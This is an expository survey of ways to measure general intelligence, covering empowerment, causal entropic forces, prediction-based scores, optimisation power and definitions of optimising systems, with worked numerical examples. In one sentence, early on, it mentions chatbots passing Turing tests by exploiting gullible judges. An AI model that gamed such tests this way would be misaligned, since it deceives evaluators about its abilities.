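In 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI has already achieved general intelligence. They inferred this from language models' performance on many kinds of task, including the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus rejected the inference in a reply to the journal.

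*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply, objects that developers can train for benchmarks and that a chatbot can pass a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. It also argues that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do so even with photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that pigeons reason abstractly about people. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable, but the models remained confident when the evidence was thin, while the people tended to withhold judgement.

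This is a good reason not to trust agreement on a single test, but it doesn't show that behaviour is insufficient evidence. Confidence is also behaviour, and a better test could have scored it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the original, more demanding idea of general intelligence, yet Legg and Hutter's own measure, universal intelligence, depends only on what a system does, not on how it does it. The economic evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, is weaker still, because it is a forecast and businesses can be slow to adopt even a very capable system.

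Their objection is more persuasive when combined with Chollet's point about chess. We can infer general ability from a person's wide range of skills because we know roughly how much anyone can practise in a lifetime. A language model may have trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, so the same range of skills is weaker evidence that it can learn new ones. Chen and colleagues could reply that a system with enough skills is generally intelligent however it acquired them. More test results won't settle whether they are right, because that depends on whether general intelligence means being able to do many things or being able to learn them efficiently.

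## Measures that use no external reward

Some researchers have tried to avoid even the final tasks that WorldTest sets. They have tried to use a formula that works in any environment to score how much a system can influence or how well it can predict.

### Empowerment

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced the idea of *empowerment*. They noticed that players of the board game Othello should generally prefer positions that give them more legal moves. Money and social rank likewise increase what a person or a chimpanzee can do. An animal with no particular aim might therefore benefit from keeping many actions available.

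Counting the available actions is not enough, because several actions may have the same result. Klyubin and his co-authors instead used *channel capacity*, which in information theory is the most information that a sender can get through to a receiver. The sender here is the agent's choice of action, A, and the receiver is what its sensors register afterwards, S. Empowerment is

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

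H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the sensors will register, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. Each action has a certain result, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent can reach. In the open it can reach five squares, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so it can reach three squares, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If walls surround the agent, every action leaves it where it was, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Noise also lowers empowerment. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off gives 1 bit, but if the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, the switch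 gives 0.53 bits.

Empowerment rises when it is calculated over more steps. In n steps across an open grid, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, so five steps give log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment for every square of a 10 by 10 maze. Squares with high empowerment tended to be a short walk from everywhere else, although the formula does not include distance or any feature of mazes.

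### Scoring a position or scoring an agent

The formula takes the maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising choices as a way to score the state, not a model of behaviour. A grandmaster and a toddler on the same square, with the same five moves and the same sensor, have the same empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent's body and its surroundings, given a time horizon, a resolution and an energy cost for each action.

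A tester could still score an agent by the empowerment of the positions it tends to reach. That would compare policies, but it would also give the agent a task, which is to keep its options open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, warn that a program that maximises empowerment will not seek out a state somebody wants if that state offers few options. For example, if the prize is at the end of a blind alley in a maze, the program will stay near the middle.

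The tester also has to choose a horizon. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent in an open field scores the same as one in a room whose walls are a step away. In the 10 by 10 maze, an agent can get from any square to any other within 100 steps, so at that horizon every square scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the measure no longer separates good positions from bad ones.

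The choice of sensor matters at least as much. Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to the open grid. When the sensor reported only the agent's position, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. When it also reported the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because different routes to the same square could leave the box in different places. The agent's effect on the world was the same in both cases. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice in its equations as a matrix that selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

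Because empowerment depends on what an agent can sense, it can also rank agents strangely. A prisoner locked in a cell with a 30-key typewriter can produce 30¹⁰⁰ different pages with 100 keystrokes. She can tell them all apart, so her empowerment is 491 bits. An agent free to roam the open grid can reach 20,201 squares in 100 steps, so its empowerment is only 14.3 bits. A writer may have great power if somebody reads her work, but the prisoner's score would be the same if the guards burned every page. In *Empowerment*, their other 2005 paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv accept a similar case. If an animal living in total darkness could make a flash that its own eyes could see, selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful in the ordinary sense.

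### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, started from physics. A gas spreads through a room because there are far more ways for its molecules to be spread out than bunched in a corner, and physicists can describe such a tendency as a force towards higher entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the same reasoning to possible futures instead of present arrangements. Their force is

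F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀

S_c is the entropy of the paths that the system might follow from state X over the next τ seconds, and it is higher when those paths are more varied. ∇ gives the direction and rate of its steepest increase, and T_c sets the strength of the force. The force always pushes the system towards states with more varied futures.

In simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of its box. It also swung up a pole hanging from a cart and kept it balanced upright, a position from which the cart could easily swing it to any other angle. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, a large disc could not enter a tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments jointly pulled a string to bring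 an object within reach, as pairs of animals do in tests of cooperation.

Those results are remarkable for one equation with no reward in it, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had to decide much in advance. They chose which parts of each system to apply the force to and which region the system could occupy. In the cooperation puzzle, they set the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. They also report that interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energy and the horizon τ was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole needs to swing through half a circle. Someone who didn't already know that time would have to find a suitable τ by trial and error. The evidence that the behaviour was intelligent also depended on goals, since freeing the trapped disc counts as success only because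 animal psychologists chose it as the goal.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised the more basic objection that the equation should produce no force in these examples. If a walker tosses a coin before each of ten steps to decide whether to go left or right, there are 1,024 equally likely paths, or 10 bits of entropy, wherever she starts. The entropy is the same everywhere, so it has no slope and the force is zero. Kappen proved that this holds whenever time advances in steps and the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, as they were in the simulations. He argued that elastic walls make no difference, because a path that bounces off a wall is a mirror image of one that would have carried straight on.

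If time is continuous, the path entropy becomes infinite. Kappen shows that a finite version can produce a force, but only by comparing the system's motion with a reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. He accepts that hidden variables might explain the results for the two puzzles, but not those for the particle or the pole. If he is right, the simulations may still have behaved as described, but the published equation does not explain their behavior.

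Entropy also doesn't distinguish what a system does from what happens to it. In Kappen's formula, path entropy is higher where random disturbances are stronger, so a boat under this force would tend to head for a storm, where the waves could throw it in any direction. Empowerment avoids this by subtracting H(S|A), the part of the uncertainty that the agent's actions don't explain.

### Prediction and compression

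Gamez's *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) proposes scoring prediction instead of reward. Gamez objects to rewards partly because earning them can depend on strength. If two agents work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres but only one is strong enough to do it, a measure based on reward will rate the strong one as more intelligent. He adds that whether a variable is named "reward" or "punishment" makes no difference to a computer.

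Gamez compares a system's predictions with its own later internal states, because it would be unfair to test a dog on colours that it can't see. Each prediction is a probability distribution, and it earns a match between 0 and 1. If an event is certain to happen, a system that gave it a probability of 0.9 gets a match of 0.77, and one that gave it 0.5 gets 0.46. The score in an environment is

(K / L) × the sum of all the matches

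where L is the length of the predictions written out in full and K is their length after compression. Predictions that follow a simple pattern compress well, so they count for less. When adding up scores from several environments, Gamez also reduces the total if the environments resemble each other. Two nearly identical mazes together count for about as much as one.

He tested the measure on a simulated agent that learned to predict what its sensors would register after each move in a maze, and tracked the agent's score as it learned. The test shows that a computer can calculate the measure for a small system, but he did not check whether the measure ranks different systems sensibly.

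Gamez himself gives the best counterexample. A system could create many internal counters that each go up by 1 at every step, and predict them perfectly. The compression factor makes each counter worth little, but the system can create as many as it has room for, and they work in every environment. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the environment. That would deal with the counters, but someone would still have to specify which states are predictions and which are the things predicted. In a brain, these states could be those of single neurons, groups of neurons or electromagnetic waves. Gamez accepts that in many cases we may have to settle for a reasonable choice.

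Language models offer a much larger test, because a program that predicts text can also compress it. Storing a character takes about 1 bit if the program gave it a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits if the program gave it 1/1,000, so better predictions make shorter files. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found that, across about 30 public language models, average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as compression improved, with correlations of around 0.95. They measured compression on text related to each skill, using code for coding scores and mathematical papers for mathematics scores.

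This is good evidence that prediction and performance are correlated in such models, though the correlation does not always hold. In Burnell and colleagues' study, instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning but worse prediction of ordinary text. A tester who ranked models by compression alone would have given the tuned models lower scores for a change that made them more useful. Huang's team could show that compression was a good measure only by comparing it with benchmarks, all of which have right answers.

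Accurate prediction is itself a goal, even if the system is never given it explicitly. Scoring it also requires deciding how much each part of the prediction counts. A score that treats every pixel of a driver's view equally gives more credit for predicting the trees along the road than for predicting that a small child is about to step into the road. Someone also has to choose the data, because every predictor does equally well when averaged over all possible continuations, as in the no-free-lunch example. Letting the system choose its own data creates a different problem, because agents built to keep their surroundings predictable tend to settle in places where very little happens, as Salge and colleagues note.

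### Comparing reward-free scores with play

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) ran an early experiment to test whether such measures agree with more familiar ones. They recorded seven agents playing three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a Minecraft task that involves chopping wood. One agent, PPO, learned from the game's score. Four used a curiosity method, either ICM or RND, with or without the game's score. Of the other two, one acted at random and one did nothing. They left ICM out of Minecraft, so there were 26 combinations of agent and game, with about 2.1 billion steps of play.

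To make the calculations feasible, the researchers shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They calculated three reward-free scores. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different screens about equally often. Information gain is how much can be learned from the agent's experience about which screens follow which actions. The third score is a version of empowerment that depends on the actions the agent actually took. The researchers also measured similarity to human play by the overlap between the screens the agent saw and those people saw.

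| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Two of the reward-free measures therefore correlated more strongly with similarity to human players than the game's own score did. Matusch and colleagues recommend such measures for building agents that behave like human players. However, the correlations may be somewhat inflated. The agent that did nothing came last or joint last on nearly every measure in every game, which raises all the correlations. Input entropy and human similarity also depend on which screens an agent reached. In addition, the researchers did not know what instructions the human players had received.

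The agents that came first are more revealing than the averages.

| Game | Task reward | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | ICM with score | ICM with score | ICM with score | Random |
| Seaquest | ICM with score | RND without score | RND without score | PPO |
| Montezuma's Revenge | RND with score | RND without score | RND without score | ICM without score |
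| Minecraft | RND without score | Random | Random | RND with score |

The random agent won three times. In Minecraft, it swung the camera around and so saw many different images. In Breakout, almost every action moves the paddle, so even aimless actions have a visible effect. The formula for this version of empowerment, H(a|x) − H(a|x, x′), helps explain the result. It measures how much easier it is to guess the agent's action a on screen x after seeing the next screen, x′. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation scores zero, because there is nothing to guess. A perfect player who always made the single best move would therefore tie with the agent that did nothing. Standard empowerment gives good and bad players the same score in the same position, while this version can rank the good player last.

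Song and colleagues reported that a version based on the actions taken correlated strongly with task performance, but their language models had been given goals. Influence may be a good sign of ability in a system already pursuing a goal but a poor one in a system acting at random.

### Generating more of the same

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples of it. The definition is meant to cover cases with no clear goal, environment or reward, such as a program that generates pictures. To measure this ability, a tester picks a set of judges, which can be people or programs, and each judge scores the original examples and the generated ones. If the gap between the two is at most ε for every judge, the system is "ε-intelligent" for that concept.

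Suppose three judges rate how closely frames resemble the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. Their average ratings are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for real frames, and 0.93, 0.80 and 0.91 for a program's frames. The largest gap between a judge's two averages is 0.10, so the program is 0.10-intelligent at drawing in that style, where a smaller number is better.

A photocopier would get a perfect score on this measure, because its copies are identical to the originals, so every judge scores both sets the same and the gap is zero. Ng accepts that systems which rely on memory can count as intelligent, and that a species shows intelligence by producing offspring. He treats the ability to learn as a separate matter. These positions are consistent, but a scale that gives a photocopier a perfect score leaves out most of what people wanted to measure. Requiring the new examples to differ from the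 originals would help, but the tester would then have to decide by how much.

Ng's measure still depends on a goal, which is set by the choice of concept and judges. In one of his examples, a system is shown a horse and produces a car, which is an excellent answer if the concept is transport and a bad one if it is animals. He also shows that Legg and Hutter's approach is a special case in which the environment's reward is the judge. Ng says people come to study the concepts that meet their needs, which he calls a pragmatic selection. That may well be how it happens, but then human needs determine what the system has to be good at.

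### Why these quantities should count

The natural reason to call an agent with more empowerment or better predictions more intelligent is that options and foresight help with almost any goal. Klyubin and his co-authors advise keeping options open when one doesn't yet know what to do, and Gamez observes that an agent with perfect foresight could plan for whatever it wanted. This is a good reason to care about both quantities, but it depends on goals, because an option's worth depends on which goals the agent might have. For example, an internet connection gives a novelist more options, but a novelist with a deadline may do better without one.

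The tester could instead define intelligence as having options or making accurate predictions, whatever their use. *Semantic information* avoids this definition by counting only the information a system needs to go on existing, but that makes survival the standard. *Optimisation power* counts how many bits of improbability a system overcomes, which requires an ordering of outcomes first.

Researchers don't automatically accept the rankings their formulas produce. Gamez wanted to change his formula when it gave a high score to a system full of counters. Salge and colleagues call the map of empowerment meaningless when every position scores the same. When the random agent came first for information gain in Minecraft, Matusch and colleagues suspected that their way of simplifying the pictures was at fault. These reactions are sensible, but each relies on a judgment from outside the formula about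 which system or position should score higher.

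## Measuring optimisation against a baseline

A tester can also rank the possible outcomes from worst to best before calculating anything. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a score for any *optimisation process*, a process that reliably moves a system into states that rank higher in some ordering. The tester finds the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. The result is the process's *optimisation power* in bits. At 20 bits, a random choice would do as well about once in a million tries.

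Suppose a driver arrives at a theatre with eight free parking spaces and gets the second nearest. Two of the eight spaces are at least as good as the one she got, so her optimisation power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. This assumes that a driver who wasn't trying would be equally likely to end up in any of the eight. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) replaces the count with baseline probabilities. If attendants wave half of all cars into the two nearest spaces, the baseline probability of doing at least as well is one half, and her optimisation power is only 1 bit.

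The score depends just as much on the ranking. If the driver had wanted a walk and ranked the farthest space first, seven of the eight spaces would be at least as good as hers. If each space were equally likely, she would score 0.19 bits for parking in the same place.

Bits come from information theory, but the ranking of outcomes doesn't come from physics. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world survives. If nobody knows which way it is set, forcing it into the right position gains one bit according to our ranking, but by the laws of thermodynamics, at least as much disorder must go somewhere else, for example into waste heat. This counts as an improvement only because we care about the switch's position and not about the heat.

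A tester who chooses the ranking after seeing the outcome can give anything a high score. Thirty coin tosses have about a billion possible results, so if we suppose that some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, that mind scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky replies that a claim about what a mind wants should shorten our description of what happens. Naming a random-looking sequence as the goal takes as many bits as recording the tosses, so the description gets no shorter. If the coin landed heads every time, "it wants heads" would shorten the description a lot, but so would "it always lands heads", which doesn't mention wanting. This is a good test, though the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, as it did for universal intelligence.

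Yudkowsky also accepts that nobody can measure optimisation power exactly outside small, formal problems. His earlier post *Optimization* (2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, but a much larger share of the working vehicles we could build from those atoms would be as good as a Corolla. The car's score therefore depends heavily on which alternatives it is compared with.

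### Effort, knowledge and solved games

In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagines two buttons. One brings about the best possible world and the other delivers a taco. If the baseline covers all possible worlds, pressing the first button counts as vastly more bits of optimisation than pressing the second, though both take the same effort. If the baseline is a random press, the first button counts as 1 bit and the second as none. The reader concludes that working out the baseline is "the entire problem".

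An agent can also put in great effort and score very little. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is really gone. The coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway, so the AI's work measures no more than 1 bit.

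Another reader compares printing 10 million bits that strictly alternate with printing 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings alternate, so printing one counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Many more strings make pleasant songs, so printing a song counts as fewer bits, though it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replies that alternating bits seem easy because we immediately think of a short program that prints them. Someone who could only try strings at random and learn whether each one passed would find alternating bits harder to produce than the song. He therefore distinguishes optimisation power from impressiveness, which depends on how people search.

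Yudkowsky treats solved games in the same way. A program can now play draughts perfectly from the standard starting position, and he calls it the most powerful possible optimiser for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient. His reason is that random moves are no better than they were before the game was solved. If the score depended on how hard the search was, the program would seem to need no optimisation power, because it predictably follows a known solution.

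In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the researcher Alex Altair argues that the measure depends on how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser. Learning how the optimiser works therefore doesn't reduce its measured power, even if we understand it so completely that its results no longer surprise us. He is right, but the tester then has to imagine the world without the system, and there are several ways to do that.

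Suppose a taxi driver gets a passenger to the airport by choosing correctly between left and right at ten junctions, and no other route works. If the baseline is a driver who turns at random, the chance of arriving is 1 in 1,024, so the taxi driver scores 10 bits. If the baseline is a taxi with no driver, the passenger never arrives, and the driver's score is infinite. If the passenger would otherwise have taken the next taxi, the driver scores almost nothing. All three baselines are reasonable, and a passenger, a taxi company and an economist might each prefer a different one.

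### Why utilities do not repair the measure

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so a measure based on it can give a higher score to a choice that is worth less on average. Suppose a diner values three dishes at 4, 3 and 0, and the kitchen would otherwise pick one at random. Making sure she gets the second dish scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best dish and the worst scores 0.79 bits on average, because the best scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0. But the toss is worth only 2 to her on average, compared with 3 for the second dish.

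The diner's values are *utilities*, numbers chosen so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average. This remains true if we multiply them all by the same positive number or add the same amount to each. Her preferences therefore don't determine the scale or origin of her utilities, which makes utilities difficult to use in a measure. Suppose we measure the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the best dish, the share is 4/7, which gives 0.81 bits. If we add 100 to every utility, the share becomes 104/307 and the score 1.56 bits, though the diner's preferences are the same.

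MacDermott and Oldenziel tried measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. This fixes the origin, but it lets an outcome affect the score even if it never happens. If the menu also listed a poisonous dish with a utility of −1,000 that the kitchen never served, the score for the best dish would rise from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. (They write that a bad enough outcome can make the score as low as we like, but their formula actually pushes it back towards Yudkowsky's original score.)

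John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utilities and bits in a different way. If a model gives an outcome probability q, the outcome takes −log₂ q bits to describe, so likelier outcomes take fewer bits, as likelier characters do in a text compressor. We can turn utilities into such a model by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Each extra unit of utility then shortens the description by 1 bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length.

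One of Wentworth's examples is turning a pile of timber into a house. Suppose the house has a utility of 3 and the pile has a utility of 0. Their probabilities under the model are 8/9 and 1/9, so their descriptions take 0.17 and 3.17 bits, and building the house saves 3 bits. If we double the utilities, which leaves the preferences unchanged, the descriptions take 0.02 and 6.02 bits, and building the house saves 6 bits. Wentworth notes that every set of utilities corresponds to a whole family of models, one for each scale. His equivalence is useful for thinking of an agent as making the world resemble a model, but it can't give an absolute number of bits, because the bits saved equal the utility gained and the scale of utility is arbitrary.

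### Conditions that conflict

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Oldenziel listed what they wanted from a measure based on utilities. It takes the baseline probabilities, the probabilities that result from an action, and the utilities, and it should meet these conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
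- Adding the same amount to all the utilities doesn't change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- If we choose between two actions at random, the score is the weighted average of their scores.
- The measure is "interesting and not weird", which means, among other things, that it tells us more than expected utility does.

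The proof that these conflict starts with the averaging condition. Any action amounts to a gamble over definite outcomes, so its score must be the average of the scores for those outcomes. A higher average score must also go with higher expected utility, so the outcome scores rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers that rank every gamble the same way can differ only in scale and origin. The outcome scores are therefore the utilities, rescaled and shifted so that the baseline averages zero.

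One measure of this kind divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. In the restaurant, the average utility under the baseline is 2.33 and the best and worst dishes differ by 4, so guaranteeing the second dish, which has a utility of 3, scores (3 − 2.33)/4 = 0.17. This measure is sensible, but it only rescales expected utility.

MacDermott and Oldenziel call their result moderately strong evidence, not a complete proof, because a cleverer choice of scale might still turn out to be interesting. The formal conditions also conflict in a simpler way, because shrinking all the utilities towards zero must leave the score unchanged until they reach zero, when the score must be zero too. The condition about small changes therefore needs an exception for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes.

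The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the averaging condition. It defines *disturbance* as how far an action moves the probabilities from the baseline, for better or worse. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't raise the score.

MacDermott and Oldenziel calculate disturbance as the sum of p(x) log₂(p(x)/p′(x)) over all outcomes x, where p is the baseline and p′ is the new distribution. When the diner makes sure of the second dish, her expected utility is 3. The least disturbing way to reach 3 is to give the dishes worth 4, 3 and 0 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so her score is 0.14 bits. The coin toss has a lower expected utility than the baseline, so its score is the negative of the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back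 to the baseline level, which is −0.02 bits. The second dish now scores higher than the toss, as it should.

Without the averaging condition, only distributions have scores, not single outcomes. The formula also gives infinitely many bits for making the best dish certain. Swapping p and p′ would give the best dish 1.58 bits, as Yudkowsky's measure does. Garrabrant's proposal avoids the problem of scale and origin, but the tester has to choose a measure of disturbance as well as a baseline and a goal.

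### From optimisation power to intelligence

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from intelligence. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that a village idiot who learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account could achieve things that Einstein couldn't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. An exhaustive search would also get the top score on any finite problem, given enough time. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". In *Optimization*, he suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, which makes natural selection look very unintelligent compared with human engineers. Requiring success across domains rules out specialists such as Deep Blue.

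One participant in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, argued that the original measure already accounts for the use of resources such as memory and computing time. This is true when wasting them leads to a worse outcome. But if there is plenty of time, a slow system can reach the same outcome as a fast one and get the same score.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits using a trillion computing operations with one that achieves 80 bits using two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thinks the second is probably much better designed.

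The two minds could differ greatly in how much they improve on random guessing. Suppose each guess takes one operation. Finding a 40-bit outcome by guessing takes about 1.1 trillion tries on average, so the first mind hardly beats guessing. An 80-bit outcome takes about 1.2 trillion trillion tries, so the second mind is about 600 billion times as efficient as guessing. Dividing bits by operations hides this difference because bits are a logarithmic measure, while operations are a simple count.

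Hanson's alternative was a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. Yudkowsky replied that someone would still have to put a value on the inputs and outputs. Market prices can provide these values within an economy, but they can't measure how intelligent the economy itself is, since a more intelligent one might value the same resources differently. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. The cross-domain requirement similarly leaves open which domains count and how much weight each should have.

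### Comparing organisms with a random search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare two amounts of resources instead of dividing bits by resources. To calculate *search efficiency*, they divide the resources random search needs to solve a problem by the resources the organism needs, then take the base-10 logarithm. An organism that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means ten times the efficiency. If we count operations as the resource, Yudkowsky's two minds score about 0.04 and 11.8, so the measure clearly distinguishes them.

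Chis-Ciure and Levin applied the measure to models of an amoeba moving towards a chemical signal and of a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Levin's earlier paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* explains that barium blocks the potassium channels in the worm's cells and makes its head burst. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium by changing the activity of a very small number of genes, even though its ancestors are unlikely to have encountered this problem.

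Chis-Ciure and Levin report that organisms search about 200 to 10²¹ times as efficiently as random search, or roughly 2.3 to 21 points on their scale. They say their assumptions are conservative and should underestimate the organisms' intelligence. But a very high score can reflect the number of ways random search could fail as well as the organism's skill.

In a much simpler, invented model, the worm has to turn each of 44 genes up, turn it down or leave it alone, and only one of about 10²¹ combinations works. If the tester added ten genes that the worm had to leave alone, random search would need 59,049 times as many tries, and the score would rise by almost 5 points, though the worm would do nothing different.

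A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed the same problem in 2008. Finding the shortest program that prints the human genome probably isn't any harder if we allow programs of up to 10 gigabytes instead of 1. But if we count all programs equally, this change would add about 72 billion bits to the measured optimisation power.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that observers define the problem spaces and have to infer an organism's goals from its behaviour. They think observers should justify these choices by whether they lead to new discoveries. This is a reasonable way to choose a research method, but two useful descriptions of the same worm could still give it very different scores.

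Their measure uses a maximally random search as its baseline, but an organism with nothing to guide it may not behave that way. *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion* describes fly larvae that kept exploring efficiently after researchers blocked activity in their brains. Their paths mixed many short moves with occasional long ones, in nearly the proportions that are theoretically best for finding scarce food.

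According to *Persistent Cell Motion in the Absence of External Signals*, *Dictyostelium* amoebae with no signal to follow tend to keep their direction for about nine minutes, so they cover more ground than a random walk would. If we want an amoeba's score to include only the benefit of following a signal, we should compare it with the same amoeba when there is no signal, because a comparison with a random walk would also include the benefit of this tendency.

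## Telling intelligent agents from other optimisation processes

Many processes move something towards a particular kind of state, so a tester needs a way to decide which of them count as intelligent. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. Gradient descent, which developers use to train most AI models, adjusts a model's parameters step by step in the direction that most reduces its errors. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, and a person can plan a holiday. Nobody would call a ball intelligent because it rolls to the bottom of a valley from wherever it is released, but it scores about 10 bits of optimisation power if the bottom makes up a thousandth of the valley and the baseline is a random position.

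Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, describes an agent as a special type of optimisation process that is "trying" to bring about a change, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. Most of the difficulty is working out what "trying" consists of.

### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called its *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls back down if we push it up the slope. Billiard balls in motion do not, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because a push puts it into a new orbit.

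One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate of x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a thousandth of the slope of (x² − 2)². The slope at 1 is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it comes back down to √2. Flint says that this would happen with any number, but changing the estimate to 100 would make the next one about −3,899, and later ones would be even further from √2.

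On this definition, optimisation is a matter of degree. Adding a robot that aims to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint also asks whether a system is *retargetable*, meaning that a tiny change could give it a different target. A small edit to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead, but no tiny change to the ball would do this. Retargetability seems close to having a goal, but a thermostat has it too, because anyone can turn the dial.

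The definition includes many things that hardly seem to be optimising. For example, a cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it starts. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring optimisation, and notes that people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. How we describe the system also matters. If the square root program also set 1,000 unused bits of memory to zero, its basin would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large and its target no larger, but it would be no better at finding square roots.

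Flint was partly responding to Daniel Filan, who had objected to judging optimisers by their effects alone. On some definitions, a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle would lose its water without a cap, so the cap would count as an optimiser of the amount of water in the bottle. Flint's definition excludes the cap, because water that got out would not go back in.

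Filan's other example is harder. A person without a liver could not earn money, but it would be absurd to say her liver optimises her bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that we cannot generally say which part does the optimising, just as we cannot say whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This reply is consistent, but it does not help a tester decide whether to score the liver, the person or the company she works for.

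In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes the opposite problem: some optimisers make no difference to the outcome. Suppose a pilot lands a plane safely, but an autopilot would have landed it just as well if she had let go of the controls. She made no difference to the outcome compared with her absence, though she was clearly trying to land the plane.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

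If effects are a poor guide, a tester could try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in 2000 and pointed out that every policy is optimal for some reward, because a constant reward makes all policies optimal. If every outcome earns 5 points, nothing the system does could earn more.

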